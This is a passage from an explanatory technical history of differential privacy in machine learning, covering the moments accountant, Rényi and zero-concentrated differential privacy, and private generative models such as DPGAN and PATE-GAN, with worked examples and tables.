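The simple formula above gives the log moment of a Gaussian step without sampling. With sampling, the attacker does not know whether Ana was in the lot, and the output comes from a mixture of two distributions.

In the worst case, the attacker knows every other record and can subtract its contribution. What remains is the noise, plus Ana's clipped gradient if the lot included her. The noise is the same in every direction, so only the direction of her gradient matters, and the problem has one dimension however many weights the network has. Measure in units of C, and let μ₀ be the normal density with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and μ₁ the one with mean 1. Without Ana in the dataset, the output follows μ₀. With her, it follows

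μ = (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁.

The accountant has to bound the average of (μ/μ₀)^λ for outputs drawn from μ, and the average of (μ₀/μ)^λ for outputs drawn from μ₀. Abadi and colleagues' program computes both by numerical integration for values of λ up to 32 and uses the larger.

A short calculation gives the main term. The average of (μ/μ₀)^λ under μ equals the average of (μ/μ₀)^(λ+1) under μ₀. Write μ/μ₀ as 1 + x, where at output z

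x = q(exp((2z − 1)/(2σ²)) − 1).

Expanding (1 + x)^(λ+1) gives 1 + (λ + 1)x + (λ(λ + 1)/2)x² and smaller terms. The average of x is zero, because both densities add up to 1. The average of x² is q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1), which is about q²/σ² when σ is well above 1. Taking the logarithm leaves

α(λ) ≈ q²λ(λ + 1)/(2σ²).

The other direction has nearly the same leading term. Sampling multiplies the log moment by q² rather than q because the first-order terms cancel. The bound in Abadi and colleagues' lemma is about twice as large because it replaces exp(1/σ²) − 1 with 2/σ², which is at least as large whenever σ ≥ 1.

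### A worked example

Take q = 0.01, σ = 4, δ = 0.00001 and T = 10,000. Each record enters about 100 lots, so this is 100 epochs. The log moment of the whole run is

10,000 × 0.0001 × λ(λ + 1)/32 = λ(λ + 1)/32.

This is also the log moment of a single Gaussian release with σ = 4 that uses every record. To a first approximation, 10,000 sampled steps cost no more privacy than one full step. Since ln(1/δ) is 11.5, the guarantee is ε = (λ + 1)/32 + 11.5/λ, and the publisher looks for the best λ:

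| λ | (λ + 1)/32 | 11.5/λ | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.19 | 2.30 | 2.49 |
| 10 | 0.34 | 1.15 | 1.50 |
| 19 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 1.23 |
| 32 | 1.03 | 0.36 | 1.39 |

The minimum is 1.23, near λ = 19. Replacing 1/σ² (0.0625) with exp(1/σ²) − 1 (0.0645) raises it to 1.25. Abadi and colleagues' numerical integration gives 1.26.

For the same run, they report an ε of 9.34 with advanced composition, which they call strong composition. A hand calculation gives a similar figure. If each step has a δ of 5 × 10⁻⁸ before sampling, the run uses half the total δ. The textbook Gaussian formula then gives each step an ε of 1.46, which becomes 0.0146 after multiplying by q. By the 2010 theorem, 10,000 such steps have a total ε of 7.21 + 2.14, or about 9.35.

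Both shortcuts understate ε, because the textbook formula applies only below ε = 1 and multiplying by q is accurate only for small ε. With Balle and Wang's exact formula and the exact sampling rule, each step has an ε of about 0.023, and the theorem gives a total of about 17. The moments accountant's advantage is therefore larger than the gap between 1.26 and 9.34.

Choosing the best λ for any run gives a general approximation:

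ε ≈ q√(2T ln(1/δ))/σ + q²T/(2σ²).

The first term is usually larger and grows with the square root of the number of steps, so training four times as long roughly doubles ε. Abadi and colleagues report an ε of 2.55 after 400 epochs, compared with 24.22 under advanced composition. If the lot size and the number of steps stay fixed, doubling the number of records halves q and roughly halves ε. A larger dataset gives a private generator more to learn from and reduces the noise needed for the same guarantee.

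The approximation becomes inaccurate when σ is below about 1, because exp(1/σ²) − 1 is then much larger than 1/σ² and the omitted terms are no longer small. In that range, the publisher has to integrate numerically.

Abadi and colleagues also fixed the noise and the number of steps before training began, as advanced composition requires.

### The 2016 experiments

Before 2016, private training had worked well for small convex models. Shokri and Shmatikov had trained a deep network on the MNIST handwritten digits with noisy updates, but Abadi and colleagues calculated that each participant's total ε exceeded several thousand, which is too large to give a meaningful privacy guarantee.

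MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Abadi and colleagues first reduced each image from 784 pixels to 60 numbers with a private version of principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the data vary most. Their network had one hidden layer of 1,000 units. They trained it on groups of 600 images, called lots, and clipped the gradient norm of each layer at 4.

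The other test used CIFAR-10, a set of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, including ships, cats and dogs. They first trained convolutional layers, which detect local patterns such as edges, on a similar collection called CIFAR-100, which they treated as public. They then kept those layers fixed and trained only the upper layers with DP-SGD.

| Dataset | ε (δ = 0.00001) | Accuracy | Accuracy without privacy |
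|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.5 | 90% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 2 | 95% | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 8 | 97% | 98.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | 2 | 67% | about 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | 70% | about 80% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | 73% | about 80% |

On MNIST, the ordinary network misclassified 170 of the 10,000 test digits, while the private one misclassified 300 at ε = 8 and 1,000 at ε = 0.5. MNIST is an easy test, and the gap on CIFAR-10 was wider even with the help of public images. The privacy guarantee for the CIFAR-10 network covers only the CIFAR-10 photographs, not the public images. The non-private baseline of 80% accuracy is also modest, since the same architecture reached about 86% when trained from scratch without privacy, and the best networks of the time reached 96.5%.

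The private networks were about as accurate on their training images as on new ones. In ordinary training, the gap between the two accuracies widened with every epoch, a sign that the network was fitting individual examples.

Lot size and noise affected accuracy more than network design did. A larger lot makes the noise smaller relative to the gradients, but it also raises q, so the budget runs out after fewer epochs. On MNIST the best lot size was roughly √N, about 245 images. On CIFAR-10 lots of 600 gave poor results, and Abadi and colleagues used 2,000 or 4,000. Adding hidden units did not lower accuracy, which surprised them because every extra weight receives its own noise. They suggested that larger networks may tolerate noise better.

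Abadi and colleagues calculated that a private method for choosing among trained models could search 6,700 settings with a privacy loss of ε = 4 for the records used in the comparison. They tried no more than a hundred settings.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues report in *VaultGemma* (2025) that a privately trained language model with a billion weights performed about as well as non-private models from roughly five years earlier. Private fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model, still performed worse than ordinary fine-tuning at ε = 8 in *Frequency-Conditioned Privacy Auditing of Fine-Tuned Language Models* (2026).

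## 2016 to 2019: Rényi differential privacy

Abadi and colleagues tracked a list of log moments during training but published a single (ε, δ) pair at the end. A pair is a poor starting point for further accounting because the composition theorems for pairs are loose for Gaussian noise. For example, a hospital that trains a generator and later releases a few noisy counts has to add up the privacy loss of both. In 2016 and 2017, theorists turned quantities like the accountant's log moments into definitions of privacy, so that a publisher can state a guarantee in a form that composes well.

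### From average loss to worst loss

These definitions use a measure of the difference between two probability distributions that Alfréd Rényi introduced in 1961. Let P be the distribution of a mechanism's output on a dataset, and Q its distribution on an adjacent dataset. For any order α above 1, the Rényi divergence is

D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E_Q[(P(y)/Q(y))^α],

where E_Q is the average over outputs y that come from Q. If the outputs come from P instead, one factor of P/Q moves into the probabilities, which leaves

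D_α(P‖Q) = 1/(α − 1) × ln E[exp((α − 1)L)],

where L is the privacy loss. In other words, one raises the likelihood ratio P/Q to the power α − 1, averages the results, takes the matching root and then the logarithm. A higher order gives large ratios more weight in the average.

In Warner's survey, where respondents tell the truth 75% of the time, the ratio is 3 with probability 75% and 1/3 with probability 25%. At order 2, the average ratio is 0.75 × 3 + 0.25 × 1/3 = 2.33, and its logarithm is 0.85. Other orders give these values:

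| Order α | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Approaching 1 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.85 |
| 5 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.07 |
| Infinite | 1.10 |

As α approaches 1, the divergence becomes the average privacy loss, also known as relative entropy. At infinite α it is the largest possible loss, so limiting it to ε is the same as pure ε-differential privacy. Increasing α therefore moves the measure from the average case toward the worst case, and never lowers the divergence.

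For Gaussian noise, the calculation takes one step. The privacy loss of a computation with sensitivity Δ is normal with mean m = Δ²/2σ² and variance 2m. For any normal variable with mean m and variance v, the average of exp(tL) is exp(tm + t²v/2), which here equals exp(t(t + 1)m). Setting t = α − 1, taking the logarithm and dividing by α − 1 gives

D_α = αΔ²/(2σ²).

The divergence grows linearly with α and has no upper bound, so Gaussian noise cannot satisfy pure differential privacy. The formula also holds for a list of numbers, such as a clipped gradient, with Δ as the L2 sensitivity.

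### Concentrated differential privacy

The total privacy loss of many small steps is approximately normal by the central limit theorem, but δ depends on outcomes so rare that the error in this approximation could exceed δ. Steinke therefore works with the average of an exponential of the loss, which gives a bound that always holds.

In March 2016, Dwork and Rothblum introduced a definition in *Concentrated Differential Privacy* that requires a mechanism's average privacy loss to be at most μ and the loss to be subgaussian around that average. This means that the tails are no heavier than those of a normal variable with standard deviation τ. Gaussian noise meets this condition exactly.

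Bun and Steinke (2016) found a mechanism that satisfies the definition but no longer does after further computation on its output. Such computation can weaken the guarantee by at most a constant factor, but this matters for synthetic data because a publisher who draws rows from a private model would like that step not to weaken the guarantee at all.

Bun and Steinke replaced the two conditions with one. A mechanism satisfies ρ-zero-concentrated differential privacy, or ρ-zCDP, if D_α ≤ ρα for every order α above 1 and all adjacent datasets. "Zero" means that the loss must concentrate around zero instead of around its own average. Post-processing does not increase ρ, and the values of ρ add under composition. The Gaussian mechanism has ρ = Δ²/(2σ²) and meets the bound with equality at every order. Pure ε-differential privacy implies (ε²/2)-zCDP. For a group of k people, ρ becomes k²ρ, so a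 family of four has 16 times the ρ of each member.

To convert ρ to an (ε, δ) guarantee, Bun and Steinke use

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ ln(1/δ)).

The zCDP guarantee has a single privacy parameter that adds up across releases, which is convenient for an agency publishing many tables. The noisy measurements of the 2020 US census rely on zCDP, as Chen, Pandey and Awan (2026) mention in *Optimal Conversion from Zero-Concentrated to Gaussian Differential Privacy*.

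To describe privacy loss with a single number, zCDP requires the bound to hold at every order. Bun and Steinke showed that this rules out some useful algorithms. Under (ε, δ)-differential privacy, the number of people needed for an accurate histogram does not depend on the number of cells, but under zCDP it grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of cells. Going from a thousand cells to a trillion only doubles the number of people needed.

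A more serious problem for DP-SGD is that sampling does not lower ρ. If Ana's record is in the dataset and a lot includes it with probability q, the probability density of any output is at least q times what it would be if the lot were certain to include her. Sampling therefore lowers the divergence of order α by at most ln(1/q) × α/(α − 1), which is about 4.6 for q = 0.01 and a high order. Without sampling, the divergence of Gaussian noise grows in proportion to α, so a reduction of 4.6 is negligible at high enough orders, and no ρ below the unsampled value can work at every order.

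### One order at a time

*Rényi Differential Privacy* (Mironov, 2017) dropped the requirement that a single line bound the divergence at all orders. A mechanism satisfies (α, ε)-Rényi differential privacy, or (α, ε)-RDP, if D_α ≤ ε for all adjacent datasets. Because ε varies with α, a mechanism's full guarantee is a curve. For DP-SGD, the publisher can use the orders at which sampling helps and ignore the rest.

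The moments accountant was already computing this curve on a different scale. Wang, Balle and Kasiviswanathan (2018), in *Subsampled Rényi Differential Privacy and Analytical Moments Accountant*, write K(λ) for the log moment that Abadi and colleagues called α(λ), which frees the letter α for the order. K(λ) is ln E[exp(λL)], and the divergence of order λ + 1 is the same logarithm divided by λ. Therefore

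K(λ) = λ × D_(λ+1).

In the training run with q = 0.01, σ = 4 and 10,000 steps, the log moment at λ = 19 was about 19 × 20/32, or 11.9. Dividing by 19 gives 0.625, so the run satisfies approximately (20, 0.625)-RDP.

RDP also excludes a kind of failure that δ permits. Mironov points out that the same (ε, δ) guarantee can hold for both a mechanism whose protection weakens gradually in rare cases and one that exposes a record completely with probability δ. For example, a mechanism that publishes each row in full with probability δ has an infinite likelihood ratio for some outputs. Its Rényi divergence is therefore infinite at every order above 1, so a finite RDP guarantee at any such order rules it out.

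### Adding and converting

Mironov's composition rule holds because log moments add under composition. Suppose two mechanisms satisfy (α, ε₁)-RDP and (α, ε₂)-RDP, and the second may depend on the output of the first. At λ = α − 1, their log moments are at most (α − 1)ε₁ and (α − 1)ε₂, so the log moment of the pair is at most the sum of these bounds. Dividing by α − 1 shows that the pair satisfies (α, ε₁ + ε₂)-RDP.

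Most readers of a privacy statement still expect an (ε, δ) pair, so Mironov also proved a conversion. Let a be the probability that the output falls in a set S on one dataset, and b the probability on an adjacent one. Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the sum of a product, gives

a ≤ (e^ε × b)^((α−1)/α).

If e^ε × b is at most δ^(α/(α−1)), this makes a at most δ. Otherwise, the right side equals e^ε × b × (e^ε × b)^(−1/α), and the last factor is less than δ^(−1/(α−1)). In both cases, a is at most e^ε′ × b + δ, where

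ε′ = ε + ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).

The conversion works for any order, so the publisher uses the order with the smallest result.

Mironov tested this on a combination of three mechanisms: Warner's procedure with 52% true answers, Laplace noise of scale 20 and Gaussian noise with σ = 10. At order 5 their divergences are 0.0157, 0.0061 and 0.0250, which add up to 0.0468 per round and 4.68 over a hundred rounds. For δ = 0.00001 the conversion adds 11.5/4, giving a total ε of about 7.6. Adding divergences gives a valid upper bound without the hard exact calculation that Murtagh and Vadhan had studied.

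### One hundred Gaussian releases

A hospital publishes 100 counts with Gaussian noise of σ = 20, and one patient can change each count by at most 1. By the Gaussian formula, each release has a divergence of α/800, so all of them together have α/8. With δ = 0.00001, ln(1/δ) is 11.5, and the guarantee is

ε = α/8 + 11.5/(α − 1).

| Order α | α/8 | 11.5/(α − 1) | ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | 11.51 | 11.8 |
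| 5 | 0.63 | 2.88 | 3.5 |
| 10.6 | 1.32 | 1.20 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 2.50 | 0.61 | 3.1 |

The best order satisfies (α − 1)² = 8 × 11.5, which gives α = 10.6 and ε = 2.52. For the same counts, advanced composition with the textbook Gaussian formula for each release gives an ε of about 24. zCDP does as well as RDP in this example because the Rényi divergence of Gaussian noise is linear in α. Here ρ is 1/8, and Bun and Steinke's conversion also gives ε = 2.52.

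Mironov suggested publishing the curve at only 13 orders, from 1.5 to 64 and infinity, and found in the experiments that searching only these lost almost no accuracy. The best order on that list for the hospital's counts is 8, which gives ε = 2.64.

### Sampled training steps

Abadi and colleagues had analysed sampling only for Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues proved a bound that converts the RDP curve of any mechanism into a curve for the same mechanism run on a random subset of the data. The bound also covers Laplace noise and randomized response, and they showed that it cannot be improved in general. Their proof assumes a sample of fixed size and adjacency by replacement, while DP-SGD usually relies on Poisson sampling and adjacency by adding or removing a record.

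For that setting, Mironov, Talwar and Zhang (2019) gave an exact method in *Rényi Differential Privacy of the Sampled Gaussian Mechanism*. As before, the problem reduces to comparing pure noise, with density μ₀, against the mixture (1 − q)μ₀ + qμ₁. Mironov and colleagues proved that the divergence of the mixture from the noise is at least as large as the reverse, so a program needs to compute only the first.

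For a whole-number order, they expand (1 − q + q × μ₁/μ₀)^α into powers of the ratio μ₁/μ₀. Under μ₀, the average of the kth power is exp(k(k − 1)/2σ²), so no numerical integration is necessary:

exp((α − 1)D_α) = Σ_k C(α, k) × (1 − q)^(α−k) × q^k × exp(k(k − 1)/2σ²).

The sum runs from k = 0 to α, and C(α, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from α. At order 2, the sum simplifies to 1 + q²(exp(1/σ²) − 1). Fractional orders need an infinite series, which the program adds up until the remaining terms are negligible.

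For example, take q = 0.01, σ = 1, a clipping norm of 1 and δ = 0.00001.

| Order α | One step without sampling | One step with sampling | ε after 1,000 sampled steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.00017 | 11.7 |
| 4 | 2 | 0.00036 | 4.2 |
| 8 | 4 | 0.00089 | 2.5 |
| 10 | 5 | 0.038 | 39.5 |
| 16 | 8 | 3.1 | about 3,090 |

Sampling divides the divergence by several thousand at orders up to 8, but most of that benefit is gone by order 16. Wang and colleagues call this sudden change a phase transition. It happens because high orders weight the average towards the rare outputs that strongly suggest Ana was in the lot, and sampling makes those outputs rarer but no less revealing.

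Mironov and colleagues released their method as part of TensorFlow Privacy, an open-source library. An accountant of this kind works as follows:

1. For each order on a fixed list, compute the divergence of one sampled step.
2. Multiply it by the number of steps, and add the divergence of any other release at the same order.
3. Add ln(1/δ)/(α − 1).
4. Report the smallest result.

A short list of orders can make the reported ε too large, but never too small. With only orders 2, 4 and 16, the program would report 4.2 for this run instead of 2.5. Wang and colleagues' accountant avoids a fixed list by storing the formula for each mechanism and searching for the best order whenever the user asks for ε. Its memory use depends on the number of different mechanisms the user has run, not the number of steps.

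### What the conversion loses

The 100 releases have the same privacy loss as a single release with σ = 2. Balle and Wang's exact formula gives ε = 2.0 for that release, compared with 2.52 from Rényi accounting. The gap comes from converting the Rényi divergences to ε, since the divergences are exact.

The conversion from RDP to (ε, δ) is loosest when there are few steps. For a single step with q = 0.01 and σ = 1, it gives ε of about 1.3, while Balle and Wang's formula with the ordinary sampling rule gives about 0.2. The next 999 steps raise the RDP figure only to 2.5, because the term ln(1/δ)/(α − 1) is added once rather than at every step. Wang and colleagues saw the same effect when they ran up to 600,000 sampled Gaussian steps. RDP at first gave a larger ε than adding up the ε values, but its final ε was about ten times smaller than the alternatives at σ = 5 and about five orders of magnitude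 smaller at σ = 1.

A single order also gives a useful bound on only part of the tail of the privacy loss. For the hospital's 100 counts, the loss exceeds 2.5 with a probability of about one in a million, but Markov's inequality at order 2 bounds this probability at only 10%. The bound is about one in 80,000 at order 10.6. At order 64 it is above 1, and it becomes informative only for losses above 8. A publisher who reports one (α, ε) pair therefore leaves out most of the guarantee.

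The ε in an RDP statement also has no direct meaning as the odds of an attack. The factor e^ε of pure differential privacy applies to common and rare events alike, but under RDP the limit depends on how likely the event was to begin with. Mironov gives the example of a (10, 0.1)-RDP mechanism:

| Probability on one dataset | Possible range on an adjacent dataset |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.419 to 0.586 |
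| 0.001 | 0.00042 to 0.00218 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000002 to 0.0000044 |

An event with a probability of one half can become at most 17% more likely, while a one-in-a-million event can become more than four times as likely. Anyone judging the risk has to estimate the baseline probability first.

For a given false positive rate, the Rényi curve can limit an attacker's true positive rate more tightly than the (ε, δ) pair. Suppose an attacker on the hospital's counts accepts a false positive rate of 1%. The converted guarantee, ε = 2.52, limits the true positive rate to 12.5%. Applying Mironov's inequality for a and b directly, with the best order for this false positive rate, lowers the limit to 4.0%. The best possible attack on Gaussian noise reaches 3.4%.

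### Better conversions and checked proofs

Several groups have since improved the conversion. Balle, Barthe, Gaboardi and colleagues (2019), in *Hypothesis Testing Interpretations and Renyi Differential Privacy*, worked out which combinations of false positives and false negatives an RDP guarantee allows an attacker to reach. This approach led to what is now the standard formula:

ε′ = ε + ln((α − 1)/α) + (ln(1/δ) − ln α)/(α − 1).

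For the hospital's 100 counts, it lowers ε from 2.52 to 2.17, at an order of about 9.6. Any publisher who still has the RDP curve can recompute an old guarantee without new noise or data. *The Discrete Gaussian for Differential Privacy* (Canonne, Kamath and Steinke, 2020) credits Asoodeh and colleagues with the optimal conversion from a single order.

Riess, Gomez and colleagues (2026) found the tightest conversion for the whole RDP curve in *Optimal conversion from Rényi Differential Privacy to f-Differential Privacy*. Any attack turns the output into a yes or a no, which is post-processing, so the divergence between the attacker's answers on two adjacent datasets cannot exceed the RDP limit. The limit at each order excludes different pairs of error rates. They proved that the pairs not excluded at any order are exactly those that some mechanism with this curve could produce. For each pair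 on the boundary, they constructed a version of randomized response that satisfies the limits at all orders and has those error rates.

Even this optimal conversion is loose for Gaussian noise. Wang and colleagues note that the exact divergences at all orders would identify the whole distribution of the privacy loss. But an RDP guarantee gives only upper bounds on those divergences, and a version of randomized response can satisfy the same bounds as Gaussian noise while being easier to attack. A tighter conversion requires knowing which mechanism produced the bounds, and later accountants use that information.

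Chen and colleagues measured the corresponding loss for zCDP by comparing it with Gaussian differential privacy. That definition, by Dong, Roth and Su, requires an attack to be at least as hard as telling apart two normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means μ apart. Gaussian noise with a given ρ has μ = √(2ρ). The smallest μ that ρ alone can guarantee is between √(πρ) and √(8ρ), so converting to zCDP and back multiplies μ by between 1.25 and 2. For the hospital's counts, μ rises from 0.5 to 0.63. An agency that knows only the ρ values of several releases gets a better result by converting each one to μ before adding them up.

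Sato (2026), in *Formalization of Rényi Differential Privacy in Isabelle/HOL*, notes that the standard conversion needed a correction after its first publication. Sato wrote the theory in Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant (a program that checks every step of a proof). SampCert, an earlier library in the proof assistant Lean, covered discrete distributions, while Sato's library covers continuous ones such as the Gaussian. It includes composition, the Gaussian formula, Mironov's conversion and the two later improvements by Balle and Asoodeh and their colleagues. It also proves a rough bound for DP-SGD with Poisson sampling, but does not yet cover the sharper series that accounting libraries use.

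## 2018 to 2021: private generative adversarial networks

Once privacy accounting methods could bound the privacy loss of many thousands of noisy steps, researchers could train deep generators of synthetic data privately. Much of the early work used generative adversarial networks (GANs) because only one of a GAN's two networks processes real records.

### Two networks in competition

Goodfellow and colleagues introduced the GAN in 2014. One network, the generator, turns random numbers into a synthetic record, such as an image or a row of a table. The other, the discriminator, takes a record and returns the probability D that it is real. Training alternates between them. In a discriminator step, the program draws a batch of real records and a batch of generated ones, and lowers the loss

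−ln D(real) − ln(1 − D(fake)).

If D is 0.9 for a real patient and 0.2 for a fake one, the loss is 0.11 + 0.22 = 0.33. A discriminator that cannot tell them apart outputs 0.5 for both, for a loss of 1.39. In a generator step, the program changes the generator's weights to raise D(fake). It computes the gradient through the discriminator, so if a higher age would raise D(fake), the generator shifts towards higher ages. Ideally, the generated records eventually have the same distribution as the real ones, and the discriminator is right only half the time.

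Many private GANs use the Wasserstein variant, whose discriminator returns a score with no fixed range. The gap between the average scores of real and generated records estimates how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn one distribution into the other. This estimate works only if the score changes gradually between similar records, so training either keeps the discriminator's weights within a narrow range or penalizes the score's slope for differing from 1.

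### Why only the discriminator needs noise

A generator step uses only the current weights of both networks and fresh random numbers. If the discriminator is trained with DP-SGD, its weights are already a private output, so the generator step is post-processing. The next discriminator step uses records from the updated generator, which depend on the real data only through earlier private outputs, and adaptive composition covers that dependence. Only discriminator steps therefore add to the privacy loss, and the publisher can release the generator, the discriminator and any number of samples without increasing it.

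In *Differentially Private Releasing via Deep Generative Model*, Zhang, Ji and Wang (2018) added noise only to the discriminator's gradients. They argued that adding noise to both networks would make the privacy loss hard to estimate tightly and degrade the models. The discriminator is also usually the simpler network. Generators often use batch normalization, which rescales each record's values using the mean and variance of its batch. One record then affects the gradients of the others, so clipping each gradient no longer limits that record's influence.

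The argument fails if the generator gets information from the real records in some other way. In *DTGAN* (Kunar, Birke and colleagues, 2021), the generator also learns from a classifier trained on real rows and from the difference between the average features of real and generated rows. Both loss terms depend on real data, so Kunar and colleagues have to account for them when they train the generator privately.

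### DPGAN

Xie, Lin and colleagues (2018) introduced DPGAN in *Differentially Private Generative Adversarial Network*. DPGAN is a Wasserstein GAN trained with Gaussian noise added to the discriminator's gradients. They clipped the discriminator's weights instead of its gradients, keeping every weight between −0.01 and 0.01 for image data. They proved that weight clipping and bounded inputs together limit the length of each record's gradient, and they scaled the noise to that limit.

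Their formula for the noise multiplier is

σ = 2q√(n ln(1/δ))/ε,

where q is the sampling rate and n is the number of discriminator steps per generator step. On the MNIST digits, q was 64/60,000, n was 5 and δ was 0.00001, so ε = 1 requires a σ of only 0.016. But the formula covers the discriminator steps that precede a single generator step, and the training plan had 500,000 generator steps. By the same formula, covering the whole run would take about 700 times as much noise, or a σ of 11. Their theorem nevertheless gives the finished generator the guarantee for one round. Torkzadehmahani, Kairouz and Paten (2020), in *DP-CGAN*, also found it unclear how DPGAN accounts for the overall budget. The limit on the gradients is loose, since it adds up a bound for every weight, so real records may have had more protection than σ suggests. The proof does not establish how much.

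The ε values in DPGAN's experiments should therefore be treated with caution. In one test, Xie and colleagues trained classifiers on generated digits to distinguish pairs such as 0s and 1s. The classifiers grew less accurate and less consistent as ε fell from 11.5 to 0.72.

Xie and colleagues also generated health records from MIMIC-III, a database of 46,520 intensive-care patients, with a yes-or-no column for each of 1,071 groups of diagnosis codes. Without noise, the share of synthetic patients with each disease was close to the real share, but the gap widened as the noise grew. They present the distorted rates of rare diseases as protection against insurers who might raise premiums. But differential privacy doesn't promise to hide how common a disease is, so an epidemiologist would treat this distortion as error.

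### dp-GAN and its stopping rule

The similarly named dp-GAN of Zhang and colleagues follows DP-SGD more closely. It clips each record's gradient, adds Gaussian noise and updates a moments accountant after every discriminator step. Before each new round, it uses the accountant to compute the δ that corresponds to the target ε, and stops training if this δ exceeds its limit.

The basic version produced unrealistic images, learned slowly and sometimes diverged, so Zhang and colleagues treated 2% of each dataset as public. They trained the GAN on the public images without noise for a few hundred to a few thousand iterations before private training began. During private training, they set the clipping thresholds from the gradients of public images, so the thresholds revealed nothing about the private ones.

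They also sorted the weights into groups with similar gradient sizes and clipped each group separately. This adds less noise to small gradients but increases the privacy loss. A record can affect every group at once, so k groups with noise multiplier σ lose as much privacy as one group with σ/√k. On MNIST, five groups with σ = 1.086 are equivalent to one group with σ = 0.49. The written proof assumes that extra groups add no privacy loss because they contain different weights, and cites the rule for mechanisms that run on separate parts of the data. That rule applies when each person's record is in only one part. The pseudocode does pass the number of groups to the accountant, so the reported ε may still be right.

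Zhang and colleagues measured image quality on MNIST with the Inception score, which is high when a classifier can confidently identify each image and the images cover all the classes. Its maximum for ten digits is 10. Real images scored 9.96, an ordinary GAN 9.05 and dp-GAN 8.64 at ε = 4. For images without labels, they trained a new discriminator and scored how well it recognized generated images, where 0 is best. At ε = 10, the score on 200,000 celebrity faces rose from 0.09 without privacy to 0.28 with it. On about 2.5 million photographs of scenes, it rose only from 0.25 to 0.29, which they attribute to the larger dataset.

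### DP-CGAN and labelled data

Training a classifier requires labelled examples, but a plain GAN produces images without labels. In a conditional GAN, both networks also receive a label, so a user can request a 7 and get an image of a 7. Torkzadehmahani and colleagues trained a conditional GAN on MNIST with differential privacy, at ε = 9.6 and δ = 0.00001.

They also clipped the gradients of real and fake examples separately, whereas earlier private GANs had clipped the combined gradient. Suppose the real example contributes (0.6, 0), the fake one contributes (0, 3) and the clipping norm is 1. The combined gradient has length 3.06, so clipping it shrinks the real contribution to about 0.2. Separate clipping leaves the real contribution at 0.6. The fake example was generated from earlier private outputs, so it adds no privacy loss of its own.

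This table shows how well classifiers did on real test images after training on each kind of data. It reports the area under the ROC curve (AUROC), which is the probability that a classifier ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing scores 50%.

| Training data | Logistic regression | Small neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Real images | 92.2% | 97.6% |
| Conditional GAN without privacy | 91.1% | 91.1% |
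| DP-CGAN, separate clipping | 87.6% | 88.2% |
| Private conditional GAN, joint clipping | 83.4% | 83.3% |

Torkzadehmahani and colleagues tracked the privacy loss with the Rényi accountant in TensorFlow Privacy, which they describe as tighter than the moments accountant. Both accountants track the same quantity, so any gain must come from the details of the calculation. An ε of 9.6 is also a weak guarantee by itself, even for the easiest standard image dataset.

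### Teachers that vote

DP-SGD adds noise during training. *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* (Papernot, Abadi and colleagues, 2016) introduced Private Aggregation of Teacher Ensembles (PATE), which instead adds noise to the results of ordinary training. The publisher splits the records into disjoint sets and trains a model, called a teacher, on each. The teachers then vote on a label for each public image. The program adds Laplace noise to the vote count for each label and releases only the label with the highest noisy count. A student model learns from the labeled images. The publisher releases the student but keeps the teachers secret, because they may have memorized records.

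Ana's record is in only one teacher's set, so at worst it makes that teacher switch its vote, which lowers one count by 1 and raises another by 1. With noise of scale 20, each released label satisfies pure differential privacy with ε = 0.1. The proof doesn't require clipping and works for any kind of teacher, including decision trees.

Papernot and colleagues trained 250 teacher models on MNIST with 240 images each. The teachers averaged 84% accuracy, while their noisy vote was 93% accurate. A general composition bound gives a total ε of 5.8 for 100 labels, but they reported 2.04 because a vote adds much less to ε when the teachers agree.

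Suppose 200 teachers label an image 7 and 50 label it 1. Another label can win only if the noise overcomes a lead of at least 150 votes, which happens with probability at most 0.24%. The answer is almost certainly 7 whether or not Ana's teacher changes its vote, so releasing it reveals almost nothing about her. The bound on the log moment at λ = 8 therefore falls from 0.36 to 0.005. When the vote is close, the general bound of 0.36 still applies.

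| Dataset | Labels | ε | Student's accuracy | Without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 2.04 | 98.0% | 99.2% |
| MNIST | 1,000 | 8.03 | 98.1% | 99.2% |
| SVHN (photographed house numbers) | 500 | 5.04 | 82.7% | 92.8% |
| SVHN | 1,000 | 8.19 | 90.7% | 92.8% |

On MNIST this beat DP-SGD's 97% accuracy at ε = 8, but the student also had 9,000 unlabelled images that were treated as public. Similar public data may not exist for hospital records.

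Papernot and colleagues calculated the lower ε from the private votes, so the value itself can reveal something about the data. They describe a way to add noise to ε before publishing it, but the table gives the exact values. They estimate that the noise would have a scale below 0.5 for MNIST and below 1 for SVHN.

### PATE-GAN

Jordon, Yoon and van der Schaar removed the need for public data in *PATE-GAN* (2019). The student is now a discriminator, and the images or rows it learns from come from the generator. Each round works as follows:

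1. Each teacher trains on its own set of real records and a set of generated ones, and learns to tell them apart.
2. The generator produces a new batch, and the teachers vote on whether each record is real or fake.
3. The program adds noise to the votes and releases the winning labels.
4. The student discriminator trains on the generated records with these labels.
5. The generator trains against the student.

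Neither the student nor the generator ever receives a real record, so only the released labels cost privacy.

The student can still give the generator unreliable feedback, as Kunar and colleagues point out. If every generated patient is implausible, the teachers label them all fake, and the student is never trained on a realistic example. The privacy loss per label also rises as the generator improves, because the teachers agree that early records are fake but their votes get closer on later ones. Small datasets leave each teacher with little training data, since 858 patients divided among 25 teachers is about 34 each. Researchers later found privacy faults in several implementations of PATE-GAN.

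Kunar and colleagues compared DP-SGD and PATE on three tables at ε = 1 and found that DP-SGD did better. They also found that making the discriminator private worked better than training it without noise and protecting only the gradients that reach the generator. Classifiers trained on their best synthetic tables had an average precision up to 18% higher than those trained on tables from earlier models, and membership attacks did about as well as random guessing.

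### How noise upsets the balance

By 2022, most new designs no longer used plain DPGAN because its results were poor. In *Private GANs, Revisited*, Bie, Kamath and Zhang (2023) attributed those results to users copying the number of discriminator steps per generator step from ordinary GANs.

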